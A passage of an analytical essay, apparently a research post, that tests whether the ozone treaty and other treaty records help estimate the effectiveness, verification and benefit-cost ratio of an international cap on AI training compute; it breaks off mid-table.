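People who follow AI policy have argued about the ozone treaty in similar terms. In an Effective Altruism Forum post on the treaty's 37th anniversary in September 2024, Dlal called it one of the greatest examples of international cooperation. A commenter objected that people wrongly treat the treaty as an encouraging precedent for much harder problems such as climate change and AI. The commenter thought ozone depletion was exceptionally easy to solve because a concentrated industry made CFCs in very few plants and could switch to substitutes.

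In another reply, a commenter pointed out that frontier AI was concentrated too, in only a handful of companies, all in one country, and said that governments could briefly pause most of them without much difficulty. The commenter did not endorse a pause or think it would solve alignment, but mainly wanted to show that people can underrate how solvable big problems are when the political will exists.

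The reply is right about concentration, at least for a short pause, but a longer one would give Chinese companies time to catch up. The reply leaves out substitutes. A refrigerator works about as well with another gas, but a company that gives up its most capable AI has nothing comparable to sell instead. The ozone treaty had the advantage of both a concentrated industry, which made it clear whom to regulate, and available substitutes, which made those companies less resistant.

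Montreal also looks easier in hindsight than it did beforehand, and the commenter wrote only that the problem "turned out to be" easily solvable. Early studies overestimated the cost of replacing CFCs, so a careful forecaster in 1985 might well have put ozone among the hard problems. Sorting old treaties by how easy they proved to be would make the "easy" class look very successful, but it wouldn't help with a new treaty whose difficulty is still unknown. An analyst should sort them by features visible at the time, such as the number of producers.

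### The widest sample available

The natural remedy for relying on a few hand-picked cases is a large sample collected according to a fixed rule. The best candidate is *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, the 2022 synthesis led by Steven Hoffman. Co-author Mathieu Poirier explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that only about 82 of the 224 studies gave enough detail to pool their results, and that the analysis covered 53 treaties. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* gives the number of treaties in each area and how many had enforcement mechanisms.

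| Policy area | Treaties | With enforcement | Pooled result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 | Consistent intended effects |
| Environment | 5 | 2 | No measurable effect |
| Human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security | 28 | 0 | No measurable effect |

The sample is less suitable for judging an AI treaty than its size suggests, although the finding seems like bad news for a treaty that covers neither trade nor finance. Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* says the review included only treaties between more than two countries. That excludes all the agreements between Washington and Moscow, and it would exclude an AI agreement between Washington and Beijing. The sample includes only five environmental treaties, and the security treaties are an unspecified part of the 28.

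The project began as a study of public health. Its protocol, Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues (2016), in *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, covers health and the social conditions that affect it, including armed conflict, trade, poverty and the environment. The protocol also required each study to measure an objective, quantifiable outcome. That rule makes it hard to show the benefit of a treaty whose main purpose is to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened, however well the treaty works.

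An analyst also can't turn the pooled results into e, the share of harm removed, because they don't give the size of the effect. The plan in the protocol was to use standardized mean differences, which divide the difference in average outcome between two groups by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the outcome varies. If members of a treaty emit 90 units on average, non-members emit 100, and the standard deviation is 20, the result is 0.5, which is moderate under the protocol. Poirier and Hoffman report that the team converted the results to Z-statistics, which help show whether there is an effect by comparing its estimated size with its uncertainty. Z is 2 both for a treaty that reduces harm by 1%, give or take half a percentage point, and for one that reduces it by 40%, give or take 20 points.

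"Mostly failed" therefore overstates the evidence. Poirier and Hoffman write that many treaties outside trade and finance either have not worked or have not been studied rigorously enough to show that they did. With five environmental treaties, it is hard to tell which is the case.

Some results suggest harm. The Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with worse human rights practices and more child labour, possibly because repressive governments sign such treaties for diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them. In that case, the treaty may have changed little, and the poor results partly reflect who signed it. One study of the Convention Against Torture found less torture a year after signing, while another found more.

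Before the synthesis appeared, Chilton and Posner (2018) had criticised this kind of evidence in *Treaties and Human Rights*. They warned that two things can seem related over time when neither causes the other, and that a country's figures for one year depend heavily on those for the year before. Ignoring this can lead researchers to credit human rights treaties with benefits they didn't produce. Insincere signatures would have the opposite effect, making treaties look worse than they are. Pooling many studies reduces random error, but it doesn't remove either bias. Hoffman and colleagues had also planned to pool different treaties and outcomes liberally, and expected the results to vary a lot.

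Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design choice that appeared to make treaties more effective. Provisions for transparency, oversight and complaints did not appear to help. This would matter a great deal for AI, since many proposals rely on transparency and oversight and contain little about penalties.

But the counts in Down To Earth suggest that this finding is based on two environmental treaties, because none of the 28 treaties in the other areas had an enforcement mechanism. Even if both had clearly worked, the calculation from the start of this section would give a mean success rate of 75% and an interval from 29 to 99%. The two may also have differed from the others in ways unrelated to enforcement. No security treaty in the sample had an enforcement mechanism, so the claim that enforcement would help one is an extrapolation.

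The trade results appear to contradict Downs and colleagues, who argued that deep cooperation needs enforcement. Poirier says that trade and finance treaties worked whether or not they had an enforcement mechanism. Both can be right if countries also enforce treaties without a formal mechanism. A country can raise its tariffs again when a trading partner breaks a promise, and Downs and colleagues suspected that punishment by individual states was often the most effective kind. States could enforce an AI treaty in a similar way if they could respond to a violation by resuming their own training runs, but that would restart the race the treaty was meant to prevent.

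Two other findings bear on an AI agreement between a few powers. Treaties negotiated among fewer countries, perhaps five or so, seemed to do better than those with hundreds of signatories. Poirier suggests that small groups may be more like-minded or feel more accountable. Hoffman explains in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that the effects were also largest when measured from the date of signing, much smaller from ratification, and absent from the date the treaty became law. Hoffman takes this to mean that treaties work by changing norms during the negotiations. But governments might already have decided to change course and signed the treaty as part of that decision, as some economists believe happened with the first CFC cuts. In that case, the treaty deserves little of the credit.

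### The reference class problem

An AI treaty belongs to many classes, and the classes have different records. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The table applies the uniform prior to four classes that an analyst might reasonably choose. It counts a treaty from the 2022 synthesis as a success if its policy area showed consistent effects. This is crude, because the synthesis pooled results by policy area and did not judge whether each treaty succeeded.

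| Reference class | Successes | Mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ozone treaty alone | 1 of 1 | 67% | 16 to 99% |
| Environmental treaties in the synthesis | 0 of 5 | 14% | 0 to 46% |
| Verified nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow | 2 of 3 | 60% | 19 to 93% |
| All treaties in the synthesis | 20 of 53 | 38% | 26 to 51% |

The means run from 14% to 67%, and classifying one treaty differently can change them a lot. If one of the five environmental treaties had worked, the mean for that class would double to 29%. The verified nuclear treaties are the intermediate-range treaty, START and New START, and the table counts the intermediate-range treaty as a failure because the United States accused Russia of breaking it. Someone who counts three decades without those missiles as a success would get a mean of 80% instead of 60%. "Success" also means different things in different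 rows. For ozone it means that the treaty reduced the harm, and for the nuclear treaties only that the parties largely kept to the limits.

The common advice to use the narrowest class that still has enough cases is of little help here. The class most similar to an AI treaty, verified international caps on training compute, has no members, and the classes with enough cases consist mostly of treaties that have little to do with AI. An analyst could instead average several classes, as Guest did for negotiating time. Equal weights on the four classes above give 45%. Putting half the weight on the environmental treaties and splitting the rest equally gives 35%, and doing the same with the nuclear treaties gives 50%. Nothing in the data favours one set of weights over another.

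It would probably be better to define the class by features that affect whether treaties work, such as depth, ease of monitoring, enforcement and the number of parties, than by subject. On those grounds, the Washington Naval Treaty, which had a few rival powers, demanding limits and plenty of cheating, might be a better match for a compute cap than the Montreal Protocol. But each added feature shrinks the class. Four yes-or-no features would divide the 53 treaties in the synthesis into sixteen groups, with an average of about three in each.

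## From the thing a treaty limits to the harm it prevents

Whether a treaty works also depends on how closely the thing it limits is tied to the harm. Treaties limit CFCs, warheads or training compute rather than limiting skin cancer or nuclear war directly, so e, the share of harm removed, depends on every step between the limited quantity and the harm.

Errors build up along such a chain. If an estimate has four steps and each is off by 10% in the same direction, the result will be 66% or 146% of the right answer. If each is off by a factor of two, the result will be one-sixteenth or sixteen times the right answer. A long chain is fine if people can measure each step, but a few poorly understood steps can make the final estimate nearly useless.

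### CFCs and warheads

CFCs release chlorine that destroys ozone, so more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and more people get skin cancer. Producers can report how many tonnes of CFCs they make. Scientists can measure chlorine compounds in the air, the thickness of the ozone layer and ultraviolet light at ground level, and cancer registries record cases and deaths.

These measurements leave some uncertainty, as the EPA's shifting estimates of avoided deaths showed. But researchers who disagree about one of these steps can collect more data on it.

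Estimating the harm a nuclear treaty prevents starts with a very good count of warheads. According to Scher and colleagues, the parties to the first START treaty carried out hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. Experts dispute the next step, from the number of warheads to the chance of war. Still, what a warhead can do changes slowly. One that could destroy a city in 1991 could still do so in 2001, so a limit of 6,000 warheads meant much the same thing ten years later.

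The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which Scher and colleagues also cite, may be a closer nuclear precedent for a compute cap. It limited each underground nuclear test to 150 kilotons to make larger warheads harder to develop. Like a limit on training runs, it restricted the size of a step in development and did not restrict existing weapons.

### A cap on training compute

For AI, the chain runs from training compute to a model's capabilities, to someone misusing the model or losing control of it, and then to harm. Scher and colleagues, who would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, say they would rather limit capabilities. They chose compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it, while the number of operations in a run is fairly easy to define and measure. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues,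 2025) proposes a similar "pause button" for large training runs and also describes compute as an indirect proxy for risk.

The proposed cap is slightly below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Scher and colleagues expected that models trained below the cap using mid-2025 algorithms would not be dangerous. They also wanted to leave a margin in case algorithms improved.

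The draft backs up the cap with a limit on hardware. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could assemble more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that these chips would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, and two years to reach 10^24.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives two conditions for a training threshold to work. Advanced models must require large, monitored clusters of chips, and any model developers can train below the threshold must remain harmless. Barnett, who also worked on the draft treaty, lists several developments that could break one or both conditions. One is distributed training, which would let a developer split a large run across many small clusters, each of them legal.

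### Better algorithms

Better algorithms are the most predictable threat to the cap. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) considers two ways to measure this progress: how much less compute a given capability requires, and how much more capability a given amount of compute yields. For a treaty, the first indicates how much easier it becomes to train a banned model in secret, and the second indicates how much more capable the legal models become.

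Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an analysis by Ho and colleagues of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the compute required halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

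One way to compare these rates is to calculate how long it would take for a model that needs 10^24 FLOP today to need only 10^22, a hundredfold fall. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, this takes ln 100 / ln g years.

| Source of the rate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until 10^24 becomes 10^22 |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 1.8-fold | 7.9 |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 2.7-fold | 4.7 |
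| Scher and colleagues | 3-fold | 4.2 |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 6.3-fold | 2.5 |
| Barnett, highest estimate cited | 60-fold | 1.1 |

At that point, anyone with 16 H100s could train the model in about a week without asking permission. Under the draft's own assumption, and if nothing slowed research, this would happen a little over four years into a halt that might have to last decades.

Progress may also be faster than past rates suggest. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates that the AI company Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, a figure discussed by forecasters at the AI Futures Project in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). METR guesses that AI itself accounts for roughly 80% of the acceleration. If algorithms alone improved at double the old pace, a threefold yearly fall would become ninefold, and the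 hundredfold fall would take about two years.

Some evidence suggests that a cap would itself slow progress, because many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that the gain could be only 20-fold for runs of 10^16 FLOP, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold over ten years. But the proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP is a hundred million times larger, so this effect probably wouldn't slow progress much there. The same paper attributes 72% of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale, at 2023 levels of compute) to a single change, the switch to the transformer architecture. If progress comes in jumps like that, a cap could look safe for years and then fail with little warning.

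The obvious response is to keep lowering the cap. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest doing so whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than any earlier model needed. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the treaty's technical body could change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but after thirty days the change would need American and Chinese approval. Members of an AI treaty would have to keep tightening their limits just to maintain the same protection, whereas members of the Montreal Protocol removed more CFCs each time they tightened theirs.

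Lowering the cap also stops working eventually, because the cap would have to cover ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban research that makes general AI more capable. Barnett thinks governments would likely need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. A compute treaty that doesn't restrict research should have a much lower h × e than one that does, even if nobody breaks the cap.

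Another option is to limit something closer to capability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. This would catch better pretraining algorithms, which a compute cap misses. But Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that developers could game the measure, since a model that never used the letter Z would score badly on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Pachocki also acknowledges that perplexity misses advances made outside pretraining. A perplexity limit is therefore one step closer to the harm than a compute cap, but less clear than a count of operations.

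### Improvements after training

Developers keep improving a model after its first, largest training run, for example by training it on difficult tasks. The draft treaty caps this further training at 10^23 FLOP for models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP each, and had released the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that a treaty couldn't stop people from using these models, but think it could prevent large modifications to them.

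A model can also improve without further training. Users can write better instructions for it, which the draft doesn't restrict, or let it reason longer before it answers. Barnett says that governments may have to monitor how people run models if longer reasoning can make them dangerous. That monitoring may be manageable if dangerous amounts of reasoning need large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching.

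Timing matters more for AI than for ozone. A CFC ban that comes ten years late still prevents later emissions, but a cap on training does nothing about a dangerous model that was trained before the treaty started. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. The weights of the largest open models fit in about a terabyte, and Barnett thinks it could be infeasible to prove to another country that no copies remain. If such a model exists when the treaty starts, e could be low even with perfect compliance.

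### One cap for several dangers

The later steps are harder still, because AI could cause harm in several ways. Criminals could use a model to design a biological weapon, or a model could cause an accident or escape human control. Scher and colleagues also warn that AI could weaken nuclear deterrence and give countries a reason to strike first. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger of misuse depends on a developer's safeguards and how it tests them, while the danger of losing control depends on how carefully the developer trains a model and how well it can see what the model is doing. Training compute affects these dangers only indirectly.

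Scher and colleagues designed their treaty mainly to stop AI from taking over, but argue that it would reduce other risks too. That seems right for new models, since nobody can misuse a model that was never trained. It is less clear that the treaty would reduce harms from existing models or the risk of war. It could ease a race between great powers, but it could also lead to confrontations over suspected cheating.

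To handle this, an analyst can estimate e for each danger and weight it by that danger's share of the total expected harm, L. The figures here are invented.

| Danger | Effectiveness | Share of harm, analyst A | Share of harm, analyst B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 0.6 | 70% | 10% |
| Misuse | 0.3 | 15% | 50% |
| Accidents | 0.2 | 10% | 20% |
| War | −0.1 | 5% | 20% |
| Overall | – | 0.48 | 0.23 |

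The two analysts agree on how well the treaty works against each danger, but one's estimate of its overall effectiveness is twice the other's. EPA's headline figure avoided this problem because nearly all the benefits came from preventing one harm. With AI, people who disagree about which risks are largest will also disagree about e, so e and L are harder to estimate separately.

### What a six-week delay achieves

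One recent estimate covers part of this chain. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that when forecasters at the AI Futures Project put this delay into their forecasting model of AI progress, it pushed back dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though they think the model slightly underestimates the effect.

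AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates AI gradually taking over AI research in three stages. In the first, AI automates coding. In the second, it matches the best human researchers at choosing experiments and learning from them, which the forecasters call research taste. In the third, it improves itself without needing people. Progress depends on compute, coding labour and research taste. The model starts from METR's data on how long a coding task AI can complete and a guess about the task length that would amount to full automation. The forecasters run many simulations with different values for the uncertain parameters.

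In most of these simulations, software contributes more to progress than additional training compute does, which probably explains most of the result. During the six weeks, Anthropic's researchers and their AI systems keep finding better methods, and the delayed training run can use them.

The forecasters estimate much larger effects for other restrictions. Amodei proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new frontier model for AI research, and committed Anthropic to an experimental 14-day wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's latest model to study this kind of waiting period. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, considered capping the share of compute a company may use to make AI more capable.

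| Restriction | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | 2 weeks to full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for each new model | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
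| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research | About a year to the intelligence explosion | Larsen and Dean |

These delays are to different milestones, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the differences are large. Each day of delay to pretraining postpones its milestone by less than two hours. Each day of waiting postpones superintelligence by more than two days, because the wait applies to every new model and slows the process by which AI speeds up its own development. This suggests that what a treaty limits may matter more than how severe the limit looks.

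The model's numbers deserve much less trust. The AI Futures Project says that only some of the parameters come from data and the rest are "intuitive guesses". METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the model, compared with 8 in METR's own alternative. The model also seems to have missed a recent acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's report that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by then.

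Even a perfect estimate for Anthropic wouldn't apply to a treaty, because Anthropic's competitors can keep training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A treaty would bind the competitors too, apply to every large run, last for years and possibly restrict research. A ten-year treaty would also stop the growth in training compute that a six-week delay merely postpones, so it would be wrong to scale up the six-week figure. Multiplying it by 87, the ratio of ten years to six weeks, would give a delay of about six to nine months.

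The estimate also covers only when dangerous capabilities arrive, not how much harm they do. Amodei said the delay was mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and the model's alignment. If the six weeks of work succeeded at either, the delay could reduce harm noticeably while barely changing when dangerous capabilities arrive. A treaty could also delay them by ten years and achieve little if nobody used the time well. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an agreement with China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

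### Can inspectors count AI?

Training a frontier model still takes a great deal of hardware, so the objection that AI is mostly software applies only to algorithms and finished models, which are easy to copy and hide. Barnett notes that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of AI chips, weighted by performance, and that a small number of factories make virtually all the high-end ones. A handful of suppliers also dominate the supply of memory and of the lithography machines that chipmakers need. CFC production was similarly concentrated, with five firms dominating it. Inspectors could count new chips as they left the factory.

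Analysts already estimate computing power by country. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much as China. Scher and colleagues say that data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide because of their size and power use, and that intelligence services could probably find those with around 10,000. International inspectors already monitor over 700 declared nuclear facilities, so the number of large data centres shouldn't be an obstacle to monitoring them.

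This is a strong argument that inspectors could count most of the world's AI chips. It is less clear that they could enforce the proposed cap, because 10^24 FLOP is small for a large data centre. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, a site with 10,000 H100s would reach it in 28 hours. A hidden cluster of 130 H100s, worth around $4 million at 2025 prices, would take three months. Intelligence services could not find such a small cluster from its size or power use, so the treaty would depend on sales records, whistleblowers and domestic police. The draft includes all of these, but they work best in countries whose governments want to find the chips.

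The cap was also set low enough that a single secret run slightly above it wouldn't necessarily be dangerous. That margin shrinks as algorithms improve. Failing to find a small fraction of the chips could then matter more than failing to find a small fraction of the warheads. If Russia hid 50 warheads out of thousands, the nuclear balance would barely change, but Scher and colleagues believe that even one superintelligent AI built anywhere would threaten everyone.

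Inspectors also can't tell how chips are being used just by counting them, because the same chip can train a banned model or answer customers' questions, whereas a nuclear warhead has only one use. Scher and colleagues would therefore start with inspectors inside the data centres. They cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop controls in the chips that could withstand covert tampering by a capable state. Barnett suggests that countries that don't trust any of these methods could switch the chips off and let inspectors from rival countries confirm it. Chips without power would be about as easy to verify as warheads in storage, but the countries would lose the economic benefits of using AI.

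Research is the hardest part to count. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research they would ban, and Barnett adds that a government might struggle to recruit the best of them for a secret project without anyone noticing. Inspectors could interview these researchers and track where they work, but that would help much less once AI systems could do the research themselves.

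## Why a benefit-cost ratio does not carry over to AI

Even if inspectors could count every chip and keep track of every researcher, someone would still have to judge whether the harm an AI treaty prevented was worth what people gave up for it. The ozone valuations cannot replace that judgment. Official American figures imply that the Montreal Protocol returned about $170 for every dollar it cost, but this does not show that an AI treaty would return a similar amount, or even a tenth as much.

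For a treaty that exists and holds, the benefit-cost ratio is e × L / C, where e is the treaty's effectiveness, L is the harm it addressed and C is its cost. Applying one treaty's ratio to another gives the right result only if all three match or their differences cancel out. Economists have transferred values in this way for decades and have tested how well it works.

### How economists move values between settings

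Benefit transfer means using a value estimated in one setting to value a policy in another. Governments often do it because original studies are slow and expensive. The magazine Choices (2005) gives the example of the US Federal Highway Administration, which doesn't study the value of travel time again for every new highway. Analysts can use the $11.90 an hour that 1997 guidelines suggest for personal trips between cities. Economists call the original setting the study site and the new one the policy site. Boyle, Parmeter and colleagues point out that the two can be far apart in time as well as space. Here the study site would be ozone in the 1980s and the policy site AI today.

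OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* describes three ways to apply a value estimated in one setting to another. The simplest is to copy the number unchanged. This works if the two settings are alike in everything that affects what people would pay. The people need similar incomes and ages, the goods need similar features, and the change in each good has to be about the same size. Substitutes also have to be about as easy to find, because people will pay more to keep a river clean if there is no other river nearby. Finally, not too much time can have passed since the original estimate. The OECD finds little evidence that these conditions hold in practice, even between one river and another.

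The second way is to adjust for income:

value at policy site = value at study site × (income at policy site / income at study site)^η

Here η is the income elasticity, which measures how strongly willingness to pay rises with income. If Americans value avoiding a death at $10 million, and people in another country have a quarter of their income, the adjusted value is $2.5 million when η is 1 and $5 million when η is 0.5. The adjustment matters for a treaty with both rich and poor members, but it cancels out of the benefit-cost ratio if η is 1 and the treaty's costs also rise in proportion to income.

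The third way is to transfer an equation. In the OECD's invented example, willingness to pay is 3 + 0.5 × income − 0.3 × age + 2.2 × education. An analyst keeps the coefficients and puts in the income, age and education of the new population. If the new population is twenty years older and otherwise the same, the value falls by 6. A similar equation for treaties would predict a treaty's benefit-cost ratio from features such as the number of producers and the price of substitutes, but there seem to be far too few treaties with published valuations to estimate one.

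Researchers test a transfer by carrying out an original study at the policy site and comparing its result with the transferred value. The difference is the transfer error. *What can we learn from benefit transfer errors?* (Kaul, Boyle and colleagues, 2013) collected 1,071 transfer errors from 31 studies and found a median absolute error of 39%. Transferring equations worked better than transferring single values, and combining data from several studies tended to help. *Measurement, generalization, and publication* (Rosenberger and Stanley, 2006) reports errors ranging from a few percent to 100% or more. These errors can come from the original measurement, from applying it to a different site, and from which results get published.

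These tests transferred the value of an environmental good between places with the same sort of good, so they did not measure the error from transferring a value between ozone and AI. An error of 39% would be tolerable, because an AI treaty with a true ratio anywhere near 170 would have benefits far greater than its costs, but the error between ozone and AI could be far larger. The UK government's *Value transfer guidelines* advise analysts to put in more effort the more accurate the result needs to be, and a treaty that might hold back a whole technology warrants a lot of effort.

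Even a well-chosen value can produce a bad total if the analyst applies it to the wrong number of people. The OECD describes a British dispute over the amount of water that companies could take from rivers, in which a review cut the number of households assumed to value the River Kennet by a factor of 75. The choice of whom to count is even wider for an AI treaty, because an analyst could include only Americans, everyone alive, or future generations too.

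### The cost of limiting AI

The ozone treaty's costs were mostly for new equipment and substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. People kept their refrigerators and gave up little. An AI treaty would also have direct costs, such as inspections and idle chips, but its main cost would probably be the benefits people miss because more capable AI arrives late or never.

There are few estimates of this cost. In *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, Guthmann (2026) asked in September how much the world would lose per unit of time if it stopped or heavily slowed frontier development, and had not seen a great analysis. Guthmann assumes that people could keep using and fine-tuning existing models. That seems the right comparison, since under a cap on new training runs the world would lose only what later models would add.

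*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, comes closest to an answer. It compares two imagined economies between 2025 and 2045. In Tool World, AI only assists human workers. In Agent World, AI can replace them, do research on its own and multiply as computing gets cheaper. Across 1,000 simulations with different assumptions, Agent World grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average, and 2.6 points faster in the median run. By 2045 its economy is about 3.6 times as large.

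Sytsma then estimates that Tool World's other advantages, such as greater safety, would have to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times annual GDP before a planner preferred it. The lower figure is for a planner who strongly dislikes risk. In the United States, where GDP is currently about $85,000 a person, the range is $102,000 to $238,000 for each person. These figures count the difference in growth only until 2045. If the difference continued after that, the range would be 2.4 to 7.7 times annual GDP.

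Many AI proposals would delay advanced AI without ruling it out, so Sytsma's estimate for timing may be more useful. If AI agents can start to multiply one year earlier, the gain is worth 60% of a year's GDP in the median simulation, at a discount rate of 8%. This estimate is very uncertain, and the middle 90% of simulations range from 20% to 380% of a year's GDP. If delay loses as much as acceleration gains, a year's delay would cost about $51,000 per American at the median.

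By this measure, a two-year delay causes as large a loss as a very cautious planner would suffer by giving up AI agents until 2045. The losses are equal despite the difference in duration because such a planner gives most weight to the simulations in which agents add little, while the estimate for delay comes from the median simulation.

All these figures probably overstate the cost of a treaty. Sytsma assumes that developers have solved the safety problems, that displaced workers smoothly find something else to do, and that energy doesn't run short. The reason for a treaty is that the first assumption may be false. RAND (2026) later argues that AI's value depends on what remains after accidents, misuse and wider disruption, so C should count only the net benefits that people forgo. If advanced AI has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, its expected benefits are at most 80% of what a model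 without catastrophes suggests.

The simulations also show why a treaty that kept most of the benefits would be hard to design. Growth barely improves when AI agents make up less than a quarter of the research workforce, but when they make up at least 90%, annual growth is more than 25 percentage points higher by 2045. The modelled gains come largely from AI taking over research, which is also what many supporters of an AI treaty fear. L and C therefore depend partly on the same capabilities, so an analyst who raises one should usually raise the other.

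### What it is worth to avoid a risk

Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, starts with the benefits. US government agencies commonly value avoiding a death at $10 million or more. This figure reflects what people would pay to reduce small risks, not the amount for which anyone would sell their life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. By the same arithmetic, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person.

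The $10 million figure already involves a benefit transfer. Economists estimate how much extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs, and analysts can then apply the result to environmental risks (EPA, 2024). The method captures only risks that workers know about and understand. Workers get no extra pay for the risk of humanity losing control of AI, so Jones has to assume that people would value this risk as they value the risk of a fatal accident at work. The figure is also less plausible for large risks. Avoiding a 20% risk of death would be worth $2 million to each person, far more than most people could pay.

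Jones's model asks how much a society should spend on safety, given that it will develop AI anyway. If it spends a total of n years' worth of GDP, the remaining risk is

δ × (1 − φ + φ × (1 − ξ)^n)

Here δ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove, and ξ is the fraction of that share removed by spending one full year's GDP. In the baseline, δ is 1%, φ and ξ are both 0.5, and the danger comes after ten years. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP each year, or 1.58 years' worth of GDP in total. By the formula, this reduces the risk by a third, to about 0.67%.

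The value of a third for e follows from the assumed φ and ξ, so it isn't an empirical finding. Jones also runs 10 million simulations, drawing δ from 0 to 2%, φ from 0 to 1 and ξ from 0 to 0.99, with every value in each range equally likely. The best level of spending averages 8.1% of GDP a year across the simulations. In 33% of them it is best to spend nothing, mainly because the risk is tiny or money does little to reduce it. None of the ranges comes from the record of past treaties or regulations. They are a reasonable way to express ignorance, but they aren't neutral, because the average simulation assumes that money could remove half the risk.

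In January 2026 Stanford GSB (2026) quoted Jones as saying that even a 1% risk would justify actions that are "economically large and meaningful". That seems right if the actions work. But the spending in Jones's baseline model goes to safety research and similar measures, and AI arrives without delay. The model doesn't show that people should pay the same amount for a treaty that delays AI, because they would also lose AI's benefits during the delay.

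To compare those benefits with the risk of death, an analyst has to decide how much extra wealth is worth to people who are already well off. Jones assumes that each extra dollar matters less as people get richer, and that the total gain from wealth has a limit. Under these assumptions, a year of life for an average American aged 40 is worth about 4.5 times a year's consumption, and even unlimited wealth would raise that only to 5.5. Ignoring discounting, a person would therefore accept at most an 18% risk of death in exchange for unlimited wealth, or 59% if AI also doubled their remaining years. This fits Jones's earlier finding that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality.

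Growiec and Prettner (2026) are more cautious in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They find that a planner acting for all of humanity would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction, and might refuse to develop transformative AI at all if the risk could not be eliminated. The second result reverses only if there is no limit to how much better off extra wealth can make people, and even then the planner would pay a lot for safety. Part of the disagreement about C is therefore about how much extra wealth benefits people, which treaty records cannot settle.

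### The same treaty at two levels of risk

The level of risk matters even more. Suppose a treaty removes a tenth of the risk from AI and costs each person $900 a year for ten years, or $9,000 in total without discounting. The annual cost is roughly 1% of American GDP per person. The treaty's benefit to each person is a tenth of the risk multiplied by $10 million.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a 2024 Forecasting Research Institute study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, provides two possible values for the risk. The study brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. By the end, the median worried participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%. The treaty is worth $200,000 to each person at a 20% risk, which gives a ratio of about 22, and $1,200 at a 0.12%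 risk, which gives a ratio of about 0.13.

The ratios differ 167-fold even though the treaty, its effectiveness and its cost are the same. The table adds Jones's baseline risk of 1% and a second treaty. The second treaty is just as effective but delays advanced AI by a year, at Sytsma's median cost of $51,000.

| | 20% risk | 1% risk | 0.12% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
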